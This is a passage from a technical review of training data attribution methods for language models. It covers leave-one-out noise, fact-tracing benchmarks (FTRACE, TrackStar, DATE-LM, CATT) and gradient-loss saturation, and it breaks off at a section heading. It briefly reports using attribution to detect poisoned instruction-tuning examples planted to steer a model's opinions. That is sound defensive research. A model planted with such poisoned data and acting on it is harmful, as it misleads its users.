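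Changing the order of the training data or the batch size also left leave-one-out scores almost uncorrelated between runs, even though these scores are the usual reference for judging the other methods. The networks were small and classified at least 95% of test images correctly, so the loss on most test images was probably close to zero with or without any given training example. That leaves little influence to measure, so the instability may be less extreme for harder tasks.

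Averaging scores over training runs made most methods more consistent. When K and Søgaard compared the average scores from 20 models with those from 20 others, the overlap for digits rose from 62% to 82% for TracIn and from 68% to 93% for representer points. Leave-one-out improved only from 17% to 26% for digits and stayed at about 10% for letters.

*IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists stability as one of four requirements for attribution methods in language understanding, along with sufficiency, completeness and plausibility. Stability is a reasonable requirement, but a method can be stable without being faithful. BM25 doesn't use the model at all, so it returns the same list after every retraining. Representer points were among the most stable methods in K and Søgaard's experiments, but on the letters they failed to identify the mislabeled examples from which the model had learned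 a planted error.

### An effect smaller than the noise

Suppose a language model gives "Europe" a probability that averages 0.80 across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Removing one encyclopedia entry from the training data lowers the average to 0.79, so the entry's true influence is 0.01. If a researcher trains one model with the entry and one without it, the difference between their probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, more than four times the effect. In about 41% of such comparisons, the model trained *without* the entry will give "Europe" the higher probability, and the entry will seem to have hurt the prediction. The researcher would need 72 runs with the entry and 72 without it for the true effect to be twice its standard error.

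Ranking documents is even harder. Suppose 1,000 other documents have no influence, and the researcher retrains once without each of them. By chance alone, the lowest probability among these 1,000 models will typically be about 0.10 below the average. One of these documents would therefore top the ranking and appear to have ten times the influence of the encyclopedia entry.

The same noise limits how well any method can score against leave-one-out retraining. If the true influences of the documents have a standard deviation of 0.01 and each retrained model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, two repetitions of the experiment will have a correlation of only 0.10. Even a method that estimated every true influence exactly would have a correlation of 0.32 with a single repetition. Raising that correlation to 0.9 would require retraining 39 times for each document. For the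 FB15K-237 graph, where one run per triple would take 7.7 years on a single processor, 39 runs per triple would take about 300 years.

A low correlation with one round of leave-one-out retraining therefore does not show that a method is bad, and the ImageNet result of Basu and colleagues is weak evidence for or against influence functions. K and Søgaard go further and reject leave-one-out as a standard for neural networks. The average leave-one-out effect over many runs is still a sensible target, but measuring it takes a lot of compute.

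Fixing the random seed makes the measured effect of a training example repeatable, but only for one training run. K and Søgaard used the same starting values with and without each example, and the results still depended on which values they used. Ilyas and Engstrom predicted such effects accurately when training was smooth. When training is less stable, removing almost any document can alter the rest of the run, and the resulting change may have little to do with the document's content.

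Deleting a group of documents makes the effect easier to detect. If nine documents each have an influence of 0.01 and their effects add up, removing all nine lowers the probability by 0.09, and a single comparison will get the direction right about 98% of the time. However, the test cannot then show which of the nine mattered.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models, so an attribution score has a spread as well as an average. In their experiments, variation from the starting values and the composition of the training batches often outweighed the influence of a single example. Pairs of training and test examples whose influence stayed consistent despite this noise were rare, and the researchers recommend trusting attribution scores only for those pairs.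 Following this advice would mean repeating the attribution on several training runs and dropping the examples whose influence changes sign or disappears, which could leave many predictions without any examples to explain them.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025) define influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for training randomness, and estimate it from a single training run. They report that the method reliably detected poisoned examples, planted to steer the model's opinions, in instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. Such examples are easier to detect than ordinary documents, because an attacker designs them to have a strong effect regardless of training randomness.

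## Tracing a language model's facts to documents that state them

If a language model answers that France is in Europe, the answer may have come from a training document that states this. Fact tracing is the task of finding such documents. Whether a document states a fact is much easier to check than whether it influenced the answer, because a person or a program can read the document without retraining the model. But a document can state a fact without having affected the model's answer.

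### How FTRACE pairs facts with sentences

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi et al., 2022) introduced FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for this task. Each fact is a triple like those in a knowledge graph, and two existing datasets express the same triples in words. T-REx contains sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated with the facts in each one. Petroni and colleagues' LAMA has a template sentence for each fact.

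The T-REx sentences serve as training examples and the LAMA sentences as test questions. For each fact in a T-REx sentence, the researchers hid either the subject or the object, which gave about 1.56 million training examples. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 580 million parameters, to fill the gaps. For a question such as "France is located in ___", the correct sources are the T-REx sentences whose annotations include the same triple.

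mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model could already predict some of the facts before fine-tuning. The main test therefore covers only facts that it seemed to learn during fine-tuning, where the right answer was not among its top three predictions before but was its first prediction afterward.

Scoring every training sentence would have taken too much computation, so each method ranks a shortlist. For each question, the shortlist contains all the correct sources, the 100 sentences that BM25 ranks highest, 100 random sentences with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. The main measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), based on the rank of the first correct source. The shortlist makes the task easier for most methods, because a correct source is ranked against only a few hundred other sentences, but it does not help BM25, whose top-ranked sentences are always included.

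### Why BM25 beat the gradient methods

BM25 counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. In this test the query includes the answer, so for the French question BM25 searches for sentences that contain both "France" and "Europe".

BM25, which does not use the model, reached an MRR of 0.78 without tuning. Representation similarity reached 0.64 and TracIn 0.49, even though Akyürek and colleagues had searched for the best layers and settings for both.

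TracIn did better, with an MRR of 0.62, when it used checkpoints from pretraining. At that stage the model had not yet begun fine-tuning on the T-REx examples, so the checkpoints cannot contain any record of how it learned from them. The higher score suggests that TracIn was succeeding partly by recognizing similar text. Both methods also worked best on the embedding layer, which is the layer closest to the words themselves. (For TracIn this is weaker evidence of word matching, because the gradients at that layer also depend on the rest of the network.)

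Akyürek and colleagues give two main reasons for BM25's advantage. First, a T-REx sentence and a LAMA question about the same fact usually name the same two entities, so matching words is often enough. Second, the model may be saturated. If it was already close to the right answer before fine-tuning, the loss had little room to fall, and the gradients contain little information about which sentences helped.

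A synthetic version of the benchmark, with 5,000 invented entities, was designed to remove both problems. One sentence might call an entity "entity-4" and another might call it "IV-entity", and the relations also have several wordings. TracIn had an MRR of 1.00, representation similarity almost 1.00, and BM25 0.88. Correct sources made up 52% of the ten sentences that BM25 ranked highest, compared with 99.5% for TracIn. Gradient methods can therefore find the right sentences when the facts are new and the wording varies, at least on a shortlist.

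### Stating a fact and changing an answer

A document's influence depends on the particular model and how it was trained, but whether the document states a fact does not. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls finding sources that support an output *corroborative* attribution and finding data that shaped it *contributive* attribution.

A reader can check whether France is in Europe using any reliable document that states it, such as an encyclopedia, even if the document wasn't in the training data. But to learn why the model answered "Europe", the reader needs to know which training documents changed its prediction.

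Park and colleagues showed in 2023 that these two goals can differ widely. They first ran FTRACE on a smaller, 300-million-parameter version of mT5. TRAK reached an MRR of 0.42, well above TracIn's 0.09 but well below BM25's 0.77. They then took 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning, deleted various training examples, and repeated the fine-tuning. With the full training set, the model answered all 50 questions correctly.

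| Examples deleted | Number deleted | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10 points |
| All annotated sources of the 50 facts | 10,780 | 12 points |

After training without any example that the benchmark lists as a source, the models still answered 88% of the questions correctly. Park and colleagues suggest several explanations. The annotations may have missed some sources. The models may also have combined facts, for example by learning separately that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or they may have learned a pattern of wording, such as that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian, and applied it to Korea.

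Another possible explanation is that the model learned the fact from a pretraining document. Akyürek and colleagues note that the right answer may have been "close to the surface" before fine-tuning, even when the model did not give it. Training the model to fill gaps in other sentences might then be enough for it to give that answer.

Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low score on FTRACE reflects a problem with the benchmark, not with TRAK. Their experiment supports the claim about the benchmark better than the claim about TRAK. Deleting TRAK's examples caused a larger drop than deleting a set of almost the same size chosen by BM25, so TRAK clearly found more influential examples than BM25 did. The comparison with the annotated sources is less fair because that set was smaller. But the models still answered about two-thirds of the questions after TRAK's deletions, so TRAK did not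 find everything the answers depended on. The experiment also had no random deletion for comparison, so chance could account for part of the smaller drops.

Deleting up to 500 examples per fact may also have changed more than the model's knowledge of that fact. Akyürek and colleagues found that attribution methods tend to select examples with the same answer as the question. If TRAK's deletions mainly made "Europe" a rarer answer, a problem that the removal tests on BERT may share, they would not reveal where the model learned about France. (Yu and colleagues later obtained larger drops on FTRACE by computing the gradients from a different loss.)

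### Searching all the pretraining data

FTRACE covers only fine-tuning, although language models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended the task to an 8-billion-parameter model and all of its training data in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained the model with two passes over the English part of C4, a collection of web text. This part contains 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens.

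Their method, TrackStar, takes the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each passage. For the fact in question, compute it only on the tokens of the answer.
2. Divide each number in the gradient by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated. This prevents a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the result.
3. Shorten the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, as TRAK does.
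4. Reduce the weight of directions that many gradients have in common.
5. Rescale the result to length 1, so that long passages with large gradients do not always win.

The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. In symbols,

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where $V$ contains the average squared gradients from step 2, $P$ is the random projection, and $R$ is the matrix for step 4. TrackStar computes $R$ as a weighted average of one matrix from the training passages and another from the test questions. The second matrix is new in TrackStar, and it reduces the effect of wording that all the questions share.

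Suppose, for example, that a gradient has only two numbers, one for the wording of the question and one for its subject. The question has the gradient (10, 2), a passage with similar wording but a different subject has (10, 0), and a passage about the right subject has (0, 5). The passages' cosines with the question are 0.98 and 0.20, so the passage with similar wording ranks first. If step 4 divides the first number in every gradient by 10, the question's gradient becomes (1, 2) and the passages' gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 5). The cosines are then 0.45 and 0.89, so the passage about the right subject ranks first.

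The shortened gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but the researchers have to compute them only once and can then search them for any fact.

### TrackStar and BM25 on the two targets

Chang and colleagues tested 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They searched for each fact in 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from T-REx and in the whole of C4. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how well a method finds texts that state the fact. T-REx has annotations that identify these texts. For C4, another language model labelled whether a passage supports the fact, and a manual check found that about one in eight of its labels was wrong.

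The tail-patch score measures influence, here as the change in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a single passage. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, over each method's ten highest-ranked passages. Gecko is a separate model that turns texts into vectors for searching, and gradient cosine is TrackStar without step 4.

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Change in probability, C4 |
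|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71 | 0.252 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages in C4 that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the model's probability for the fact two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. Training on the Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating the fact raised that probability by only 0.52 points, less than training on the sentences TrackStar chose.

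These results agree with those of Park and colleagues, but the tail-patch score is weaker evidence than retraining. The score favors gradient methods, because a gradient score estimates what a training step on the passage would do. TrackStar even rescales gradients with the same estimates that the training algorithm uses. The tail-patch score also measures what the finished model can still learn from a passage. If the model learned a fact thoroughly from an encyclopedia entry during pretraining, it may now predict the entry so well that another step on it changes almost nothing, which would give the entry a low score.

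Chang and colleagues always traced the correct answer, even though the 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong. So for almost 30% of the facts, the main results are about an answer the model did not give.

Results also depend on the size of the search. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on shortlists like those in FTRACE, it reached an MRR of 0.40, close to the original result. On all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001 and its tail-patch score was slightly negative. They attribute the poor results mainly to TRAK's output function and to its not rescaling gradients to the same length. The gradient dot product, which also skips the rescaling, failed on C4 with an MRR of 0.003 and a gain of only 0.04 points, often because it selected long, irrelevant passages. A low MRR can therefore come from a poor method or from a real difference between stating a fact and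 influencing an answer.

### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues classified TrackStar's top ten passages for each fact by content. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched the name of one of the entities. Across all the facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Such passages could make the model more likely to give that answer in general, such as by guessing "English" for any question about a language.

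Other passages seem to support a guess based on a name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have learned to associate the first name with Ethiopia and then chosen the capital. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes it likely that he spoke Dutch but does not state it.

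Some of the selected passages have no apparent connection to the question. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues treat such passages as noise.

When a fact was very common, fewer of the top ten passages stated it, which seems backward. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns these facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training. Some of the questions were also faulty. One used "City" as the name of a particular place in Finland.

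The same search can help explain errors. Chang and colleagues traced the model's wrong answers and found passages that supported 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, but the model answered "actor", and the top passage described him as both. Most of the other passages matched the question only partly, which suggests that the model had guessed.

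Larger models and longer training both raised TrackStar's MRR. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on passages that state the fact. This is plausible, but MRR could also rise because the gradients of better models distinguish facts more clearly, which would make relevant passages easier to find even if the models learned from the same ones. Deleting the passages that state a fact before pretraining models of different sizes would help to separate the two explanations.

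### A benchmark where BM25 falls behind

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks such as FTRACE favor methods that match words. Their set of tests for attribution methods, *DATE-LM*, includes a factual test that teaches a model false answers. They chose 20 entities that are the correct answers to many questions and replaced each with another entity in half of its training examples. One example states that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. The training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated ones.

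After fine-tuning, the model sometimes makes the same replacement when it answers new questions. For example, it might answer "Canada" instead of "Italy" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. An attribution method should then rank the training examples that replaced Italy with Canada highly.

Jiao and colleagues also ran a version of FTRACE with 285 facts and 6,708 training examples. The table gives the share of correct sources that each method ranked in its top 50 on each of the two tests. LESS is a form of gradient cosine that accounts for the training algorithm. The researchers did not run EK-FAC on the larger model.

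| Method | FTRACE, Pythia-1B | False answers, Pythia-1B | FTRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | False answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 78.0% | 30.5% | 86.6% | 31.3% |
| Representation similarity | 12.0% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 62.5% |
| Gradient dot product | 11.3% | 46.6% | 1.3% | 22.6% |
| Gradient cosine | 22.6% | 49.3% | 25.7% | 62.6% |
| LESS | 17.4% | 50.0% | 3.6% | 49.1% |
| EK-FAC | 13.2% | 46.5% | – | – |

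BM25 leads by a wide margin on FTRACE but trails most of the other methods on the false answers. It still beats the gradient dot product on the larger model. On Pythia-1B, its MRR of 0.771 is also slightly higher than that of the dot product (0.768) and EK-FAC (0.766).

Jiao and colleagues consider the new test a fairer comparison, but it also changes the task, because the training data need not state where Ferrero died. The correct sources are the examples that trained the model to replace Italy with Canada, and they may share little more than the word "Canada" with the question. The result therefore shows that BM25 is poor at finding the source of a learned habit, but not that it is poor at finding documents that state a fact.

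On FTRACE, they also retrained the models without the ten examples that each method ranked highest. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 29% of the questions correctly after LESS's deletions and 39% after BM25's. LESS's deletions lowered accuracy more, even though LESS had placed less than 4% of the annotated sources in its top 50. Both smaller models showed the same pattern, which matches the result of Park and colleagues but with far fewer deletions.

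On the false answers, gradient cosine and representation similarity each found about 63% of the correct sources for Llama 3.1 8B, but deleting the examples they ranked highest had very different effects. After the top ten examples for each entity were deleted, the model still gave the false answer in 1% of cases with gradient cosine, 20% with representation similarity and 27% with BM25.

However, the researchers had selected questions that the original model answered falsely every time, so any retraining could lower the rate. Each entity had roughly 60 altered examples on average, and most of them stayed in the training set. Even after the least effective deletions, the rate on the larger model fell from 100% to 33%, a suspiciously large drop for removing ten examples. Without random deletions for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from retraining alone.

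### Observing large pretrained models

Retraining large pretrained models is infeasible, so researchers often just inspect the documents that a method selects. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to select passages for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The influential passages tended to share words with the prompt and the answer in smaller models, but were more often related in meaning in larger ones, and some of these were in another language.

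However, a passage had almost no estimated influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt and answer. For the prompt "France is located in", a sentence that mentions Europe before France might score close to zero, even though it states the fact. BM25, which ignores word order, would rank that sentence highly.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) compares the documents that influence a model's answers to factual questions with those that influence its answers to reasoning questions, such as simple mathematics. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed between questions. For reasoning questions, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, and they often demonstrated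 a method, for example with a formula or code.

This suggests that it is reasonable to look for a document stating the answer when a model recalls a fact, but not when it works something out. However, Chang and colleagues point out that both earlier projects covered fewer than 100 predictions and searched only a small part of the pretraining data. The searches may therefore have missed the most influential document.

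OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of a model's output word for word. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from its training data, but not that the matching passage influenced the output. If there is no match, the model is unlikely to have copied the wording, though it could still have learned the fact from a paraphrase.

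Inspecting influential documents can also suggest what a model depends on, but confirming it requires changing the training data. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic output from a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores reflected toxic content, but also common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed only the relevant tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

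## Tests in which the responsible examples are known in advance

Suppose researchers invent a country called Velmar, write five passages that give its capital as Osk, and fine-tune a language model on these passages and thousands of others. If the model then answers that the capital is Osk, it must have learned this from the five passages, because neither name occurs anywhere else. An attribution method should rank those passages first, and the researchers can check this without retraining the model. They can also alter the data, for example by adding more passages about Velmar, to find out when a method fails.

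This design establishes where the model learned the fact, but other passages can still affect the answer. A passage that gives another country's capital in the same wording as the question may make the model more likely to answer with a city. A method that ranks such a passage highly fails the test, even if it estimated the passage's influence correctly.

### Rules in a graph of royal families

*A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue, 2021) uses logical rules to produce correct explanations for a knowledge graph. A program applies the rules to a graph of royal families, adds every triple that follows, and records which triples it used. In this graph, for example, Louis XIV is a parent of Princess Marie Anne, and Anne of Austria is a parent of Louis XIV. The program adds a triple making Anne of Austria a grandparent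 of Marie Anne, and the two parent triples are the correct explanation for the new one. Other rules reverse a single triple. If X is the spouse of Y, then Y is the spouse of X, and if X is the successor of Y, then Y is the predecessor of X.

Halliwell and colleagues tested two explainers on a relational graph convolutional network (RGCN), which computes each entity's vector from those of its neighbors in the graph. GNNExplainer learns which links to keep to preserve the most informative part of the graph. ExplaiNE measures how weakening or removing a link to a neighboring entity changes the predicted probability. The table gives each explainer's average Jaccard similarity to the correct explanation, which is the number of triples in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If the correct explanation has two triples, an explanation of 15 triples that includes both would score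 2/15, or 0.13.

| Predicted relation | Triples in the correct explanation | GNNExplainer | ExplaiNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 1 | 0.328 | 0.388 |
| Successor | 1 | 0.178 | 0.314 |
| Predecessor | 1 | 0.178 | 0.363 |
| Grandparent | 2 | 0.133 | 0.135 |

GNNExplainer always included the correct triples, but its explanations were often far too long, averaging up to 20 triples. ExplaiNE was more selective but often chose the wrong triple. For the marriage of Albert III of Everstein to Richeza of Poland, for example, it returned Richeza's marriage to Alfonso VIII of León and Castile.

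Some of the published figures are inconsistent. If an explanation contains every correct triple, its Jaccard similarity equals its precision, the share of its triples that are correct. Yet GNNExplainer's reported precision is twice its Jaccard similarity for spouses (0.656) and half of it for grandparents (0.067). The results also provide little evidence about the methods in earlier sections, because Halliwell and colleagues did not test CRIAGE, Kelpie, gradient rollback or influence functions. GNNExplainer looks for the links that a trained RGCN relies on when it makes a prediction, which may differ from the triples that shaped its parameters during training.

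A model may not use the rules that hold in the data, because it isn't given them and can learn any regularity that helps it predict the triples. Halliwell and colleagues note that a predecessor is sometimes also a parent, so parent triples could explain a succession too. They split the relations between two graphs to prevent such alternative explanations, but the graph with parent triples also contains marriages. A model could infer that two people are married from the fact that they have a child together, and an explainer that correctly reported this reasoning would score zero. The RGCN's accuracy was only 70% to 75% on the two graphs as a whole, so it probably didn't apply the rules consistently.

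Later work from the same group addresses predictions with more than one correct explanation. In *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue point out that no earlier dataset provided several correct explanations for comparison. *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations* adds user scores. The scores can reflect that some explanations are better than others, but they make the benchmark partly a test of plausibility.

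### Sanity tests for classifiers

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for attribution scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues later took their similarity measures for knowledge graph triples from this paper. The requirements are:

- *Model randomization*: the ranking should change completely when random parameters replace the trained ones.
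- *Identical class*: the top-ranked training example should have the label that the model predicted.
- *Identical subclass*: the researchers randomly merge the original classes into two groups, A and B, and train a model to predict only the group. The top-ranked example should still come from the same original class.

The subclass test comes closest to having a known answer. If cats and trucks are both in group A, nothing about trucks helps the model recognize that cats belong there, so it presumably learned this from the cats. Preliminary experiments indicated that the models distinguished the original classes.

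Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of tabular measurements. The last two columns of the table give average success rates.

| Score | Passed model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw inputs | No | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine of representations from all layers | No | 87% | 74% |
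| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| Gradient dot product | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 100% | 75% |

A later paper, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), reuses the two class tests. It states that if the classes are equally large, the success rate of random choice is one divided by the number of classes. For ten classes, that is 10%.

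Influence functions did badly because a few training examples have very large gradients. If the test example's gradient has length 1, a relevant training example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. An unrelated outlier with a gradient of length 30 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 1.5, so it ranks higher. Such outliers came first for many test images, whatever their class. Dividing by the gradient's length solves this problem, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found with BERT.

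The near-perfect result of gradient cosine in the class test is partly built into the formula. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that

$$\cos(g_q,g_z)=\cos(r_q,r_z)\,\cos(x_q,x_z)$$

where $x$ is the input and $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities minus 1 at the label. If two examples have the same label, $\cos(r_q,r_z)$ can't be negative, but it can be if the labels differ. The score therefore compares the labels directly. This factor does not help in the subclass test, where by itself it did no better than chance.

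Hanawa and colleagues rightly describe the two class tests as checks of plausibility, because the most influential example can have a different label. Comparing raw inputs, which does not use the model, passed the subclass test 62% of the time, about twice as often as influence functions. Only the randomization test concerns faithfulness, and passing it shows that a score depends on the model, but not that the score is right.

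### Looking for a known flaw in the training data

Another approach starts from an artifact that a model is known to exploit. Reviews in the IMDB film dataset sometimes include the reviewer's rating, such as "8/10", so a model can judge the sentiment without understanding the text. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with the opposite extreme changed 38%.

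Training-feature attribution is meant to find the artifact by combining attribution with highlighting. It ranks the training reviews by influence, identifies the words that made the highest- and lowest-ranked reviews influential, and reports the five words that come up most often. A simpler version trains a small classifier to distinguish the most influential reviews from the least influential by their words, then reports the words with the largest weights.

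Highlighting words in the test review itself put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words in 64% or 78% of cases, depending on the technique. The six combined methods did so in 48% to 99% of cases. Relative influence without highlighting never did, presumably because it counted every word in an influential review equally, so common words filled the list. A person reading the reviews might still have noticed the ratings.

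The 99% may also be too high. Even the most drastic change to the rating reversed only 38% of the predictions, although it made the model less confident in others. So a method that reports ratings for nearly every review may be reporting a general pattern in the training data, whether or not a given prediction depended on it.

The combined methods also helped with word overlap, the artifact that Han and colleagues studied in inference models. Relative influence alone had a detection rate of 32%, compared with 17% for a random baseline. Combining relative influence with highlighted words raised the rate to about 40%, while combining representation similarity with highlighted words gave 72% to 81%. In both cases, the researchers chose test examples that contained the artifact. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would first have to find examples that expose it, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues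 call the biggest challenge.

### The design of CATT

In their October 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) from invented facts. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of fact.

In *Function Bindings*, the model learns new functions, each of which returns a single value for every input. For example, f7 might always return v7. The researchers added both names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so pretraining can't have taught the model anything about them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. None of the documents contains the inputs or the phrase "the output of" used in test questions such as "The output of f7(67) is".

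In *Rule Routings*, the model learns to send objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. Each object has four yes-or-no properties, only one of which determines the queue. A suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. The test questions use new words for the objects, such as "valise" for "suitcase", and combinations of properties that did not occur in training.

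Yu and colleagues varied the number of facts from 25 to 100 and the number of documents about each fact from 1 to 50. For Function Bindings, they also made versions with as many distractors as genuine documents. A distractor is a short line with the exact form of a test question but a different function, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7".

If there are 50 documents about a fact, recall here is the share of them that a method ranks among its top 50. Random ranking would give 2% without distractors and 1% with them.

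### Repetition and distractors

The table gives recall for Function Bindings with 50 facts and no distractors. TRAK appears twice because Yu and colleagues shortened its gradients once to the usual 4,000 numbers and once to 126,976.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
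| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Much of this fall comes from shortening the gradients too far, since TRAK still found about half of the documents with longer gradients. With each gradient shortened to 4,000 numbers, TRAK has to distinguish 50 documents when each fact has one, and 2,500 when each fact has 50.

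The columns of the table also differ in how many times the model saw each document, not just in how many documents state each fact. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only 4 times when there were 50. After 200 passes, the model has probably memorized the document, which could affect attribution independently of how many documents state the fact. Training for the same number of passes in every column would separate the two effects, though the total amount of training would then vary.

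Distractors lowered scores even more. Both versions of TRAK fell to 0.01 or below, and EK-FAC averaged 0.06. Representation similarity found none of the documents, which is unsurprising because the distractors look exactly like the questions. On Rule Routings, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

A method that ranks a distractor highly may be right about its influence. The line about g7 ends in v7, the correct answer to the question about f7, so training on it could make the model more likely to give that answer after the same wording. Yu and colleagues treat the distractors as irrelevant because those lines don't state the fact. Deleting them and retraining would show whether they affect the answers, but the CATT results measure only retrieval.

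### Why cross-entropy mutes confident tokens

Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the loss from which researchers compute the gradients. The usual training loss on a token, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are

$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl(-\log p\bigr)=-\frac{1}{p},\qquad
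\frac{d}{dp}\Bigl(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr)=-\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{1-p}=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first is the second multiplied by $1-p$. By the chain rule, the same is true of the gradients with respect to the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient, but it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At $p=0.5$ it is half the size of the log-odds gradient, and at $p=0.99$ it is one hundredth. After fine-tuning, a model is often very confident about the tokens that state what it has learned. In a document about f7, "v7" may therefore contribute less to the score than an unpredictable word in the introduction.

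This is the saturation problem that Akyürek and colleagues suspected in FTRACE. It should affect gradient similarity most, because an exact inverse Hessian can cancel the factor in simple cases. For a single yes-or-no output, cross-entropy has a slope of size $1-p$ and a curvature of $p(1-p)$, so dividing the slope by the curvature leaves $1/p$. That may be why EK-FAC did so much better than the gradient dot product on Function Bindings.

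TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. In the runs with distractors, this factor was below 0.01 for the genuine documents, which the model had memorized, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. The distractors therefore received about 20 times as much weight.

### Two remedies

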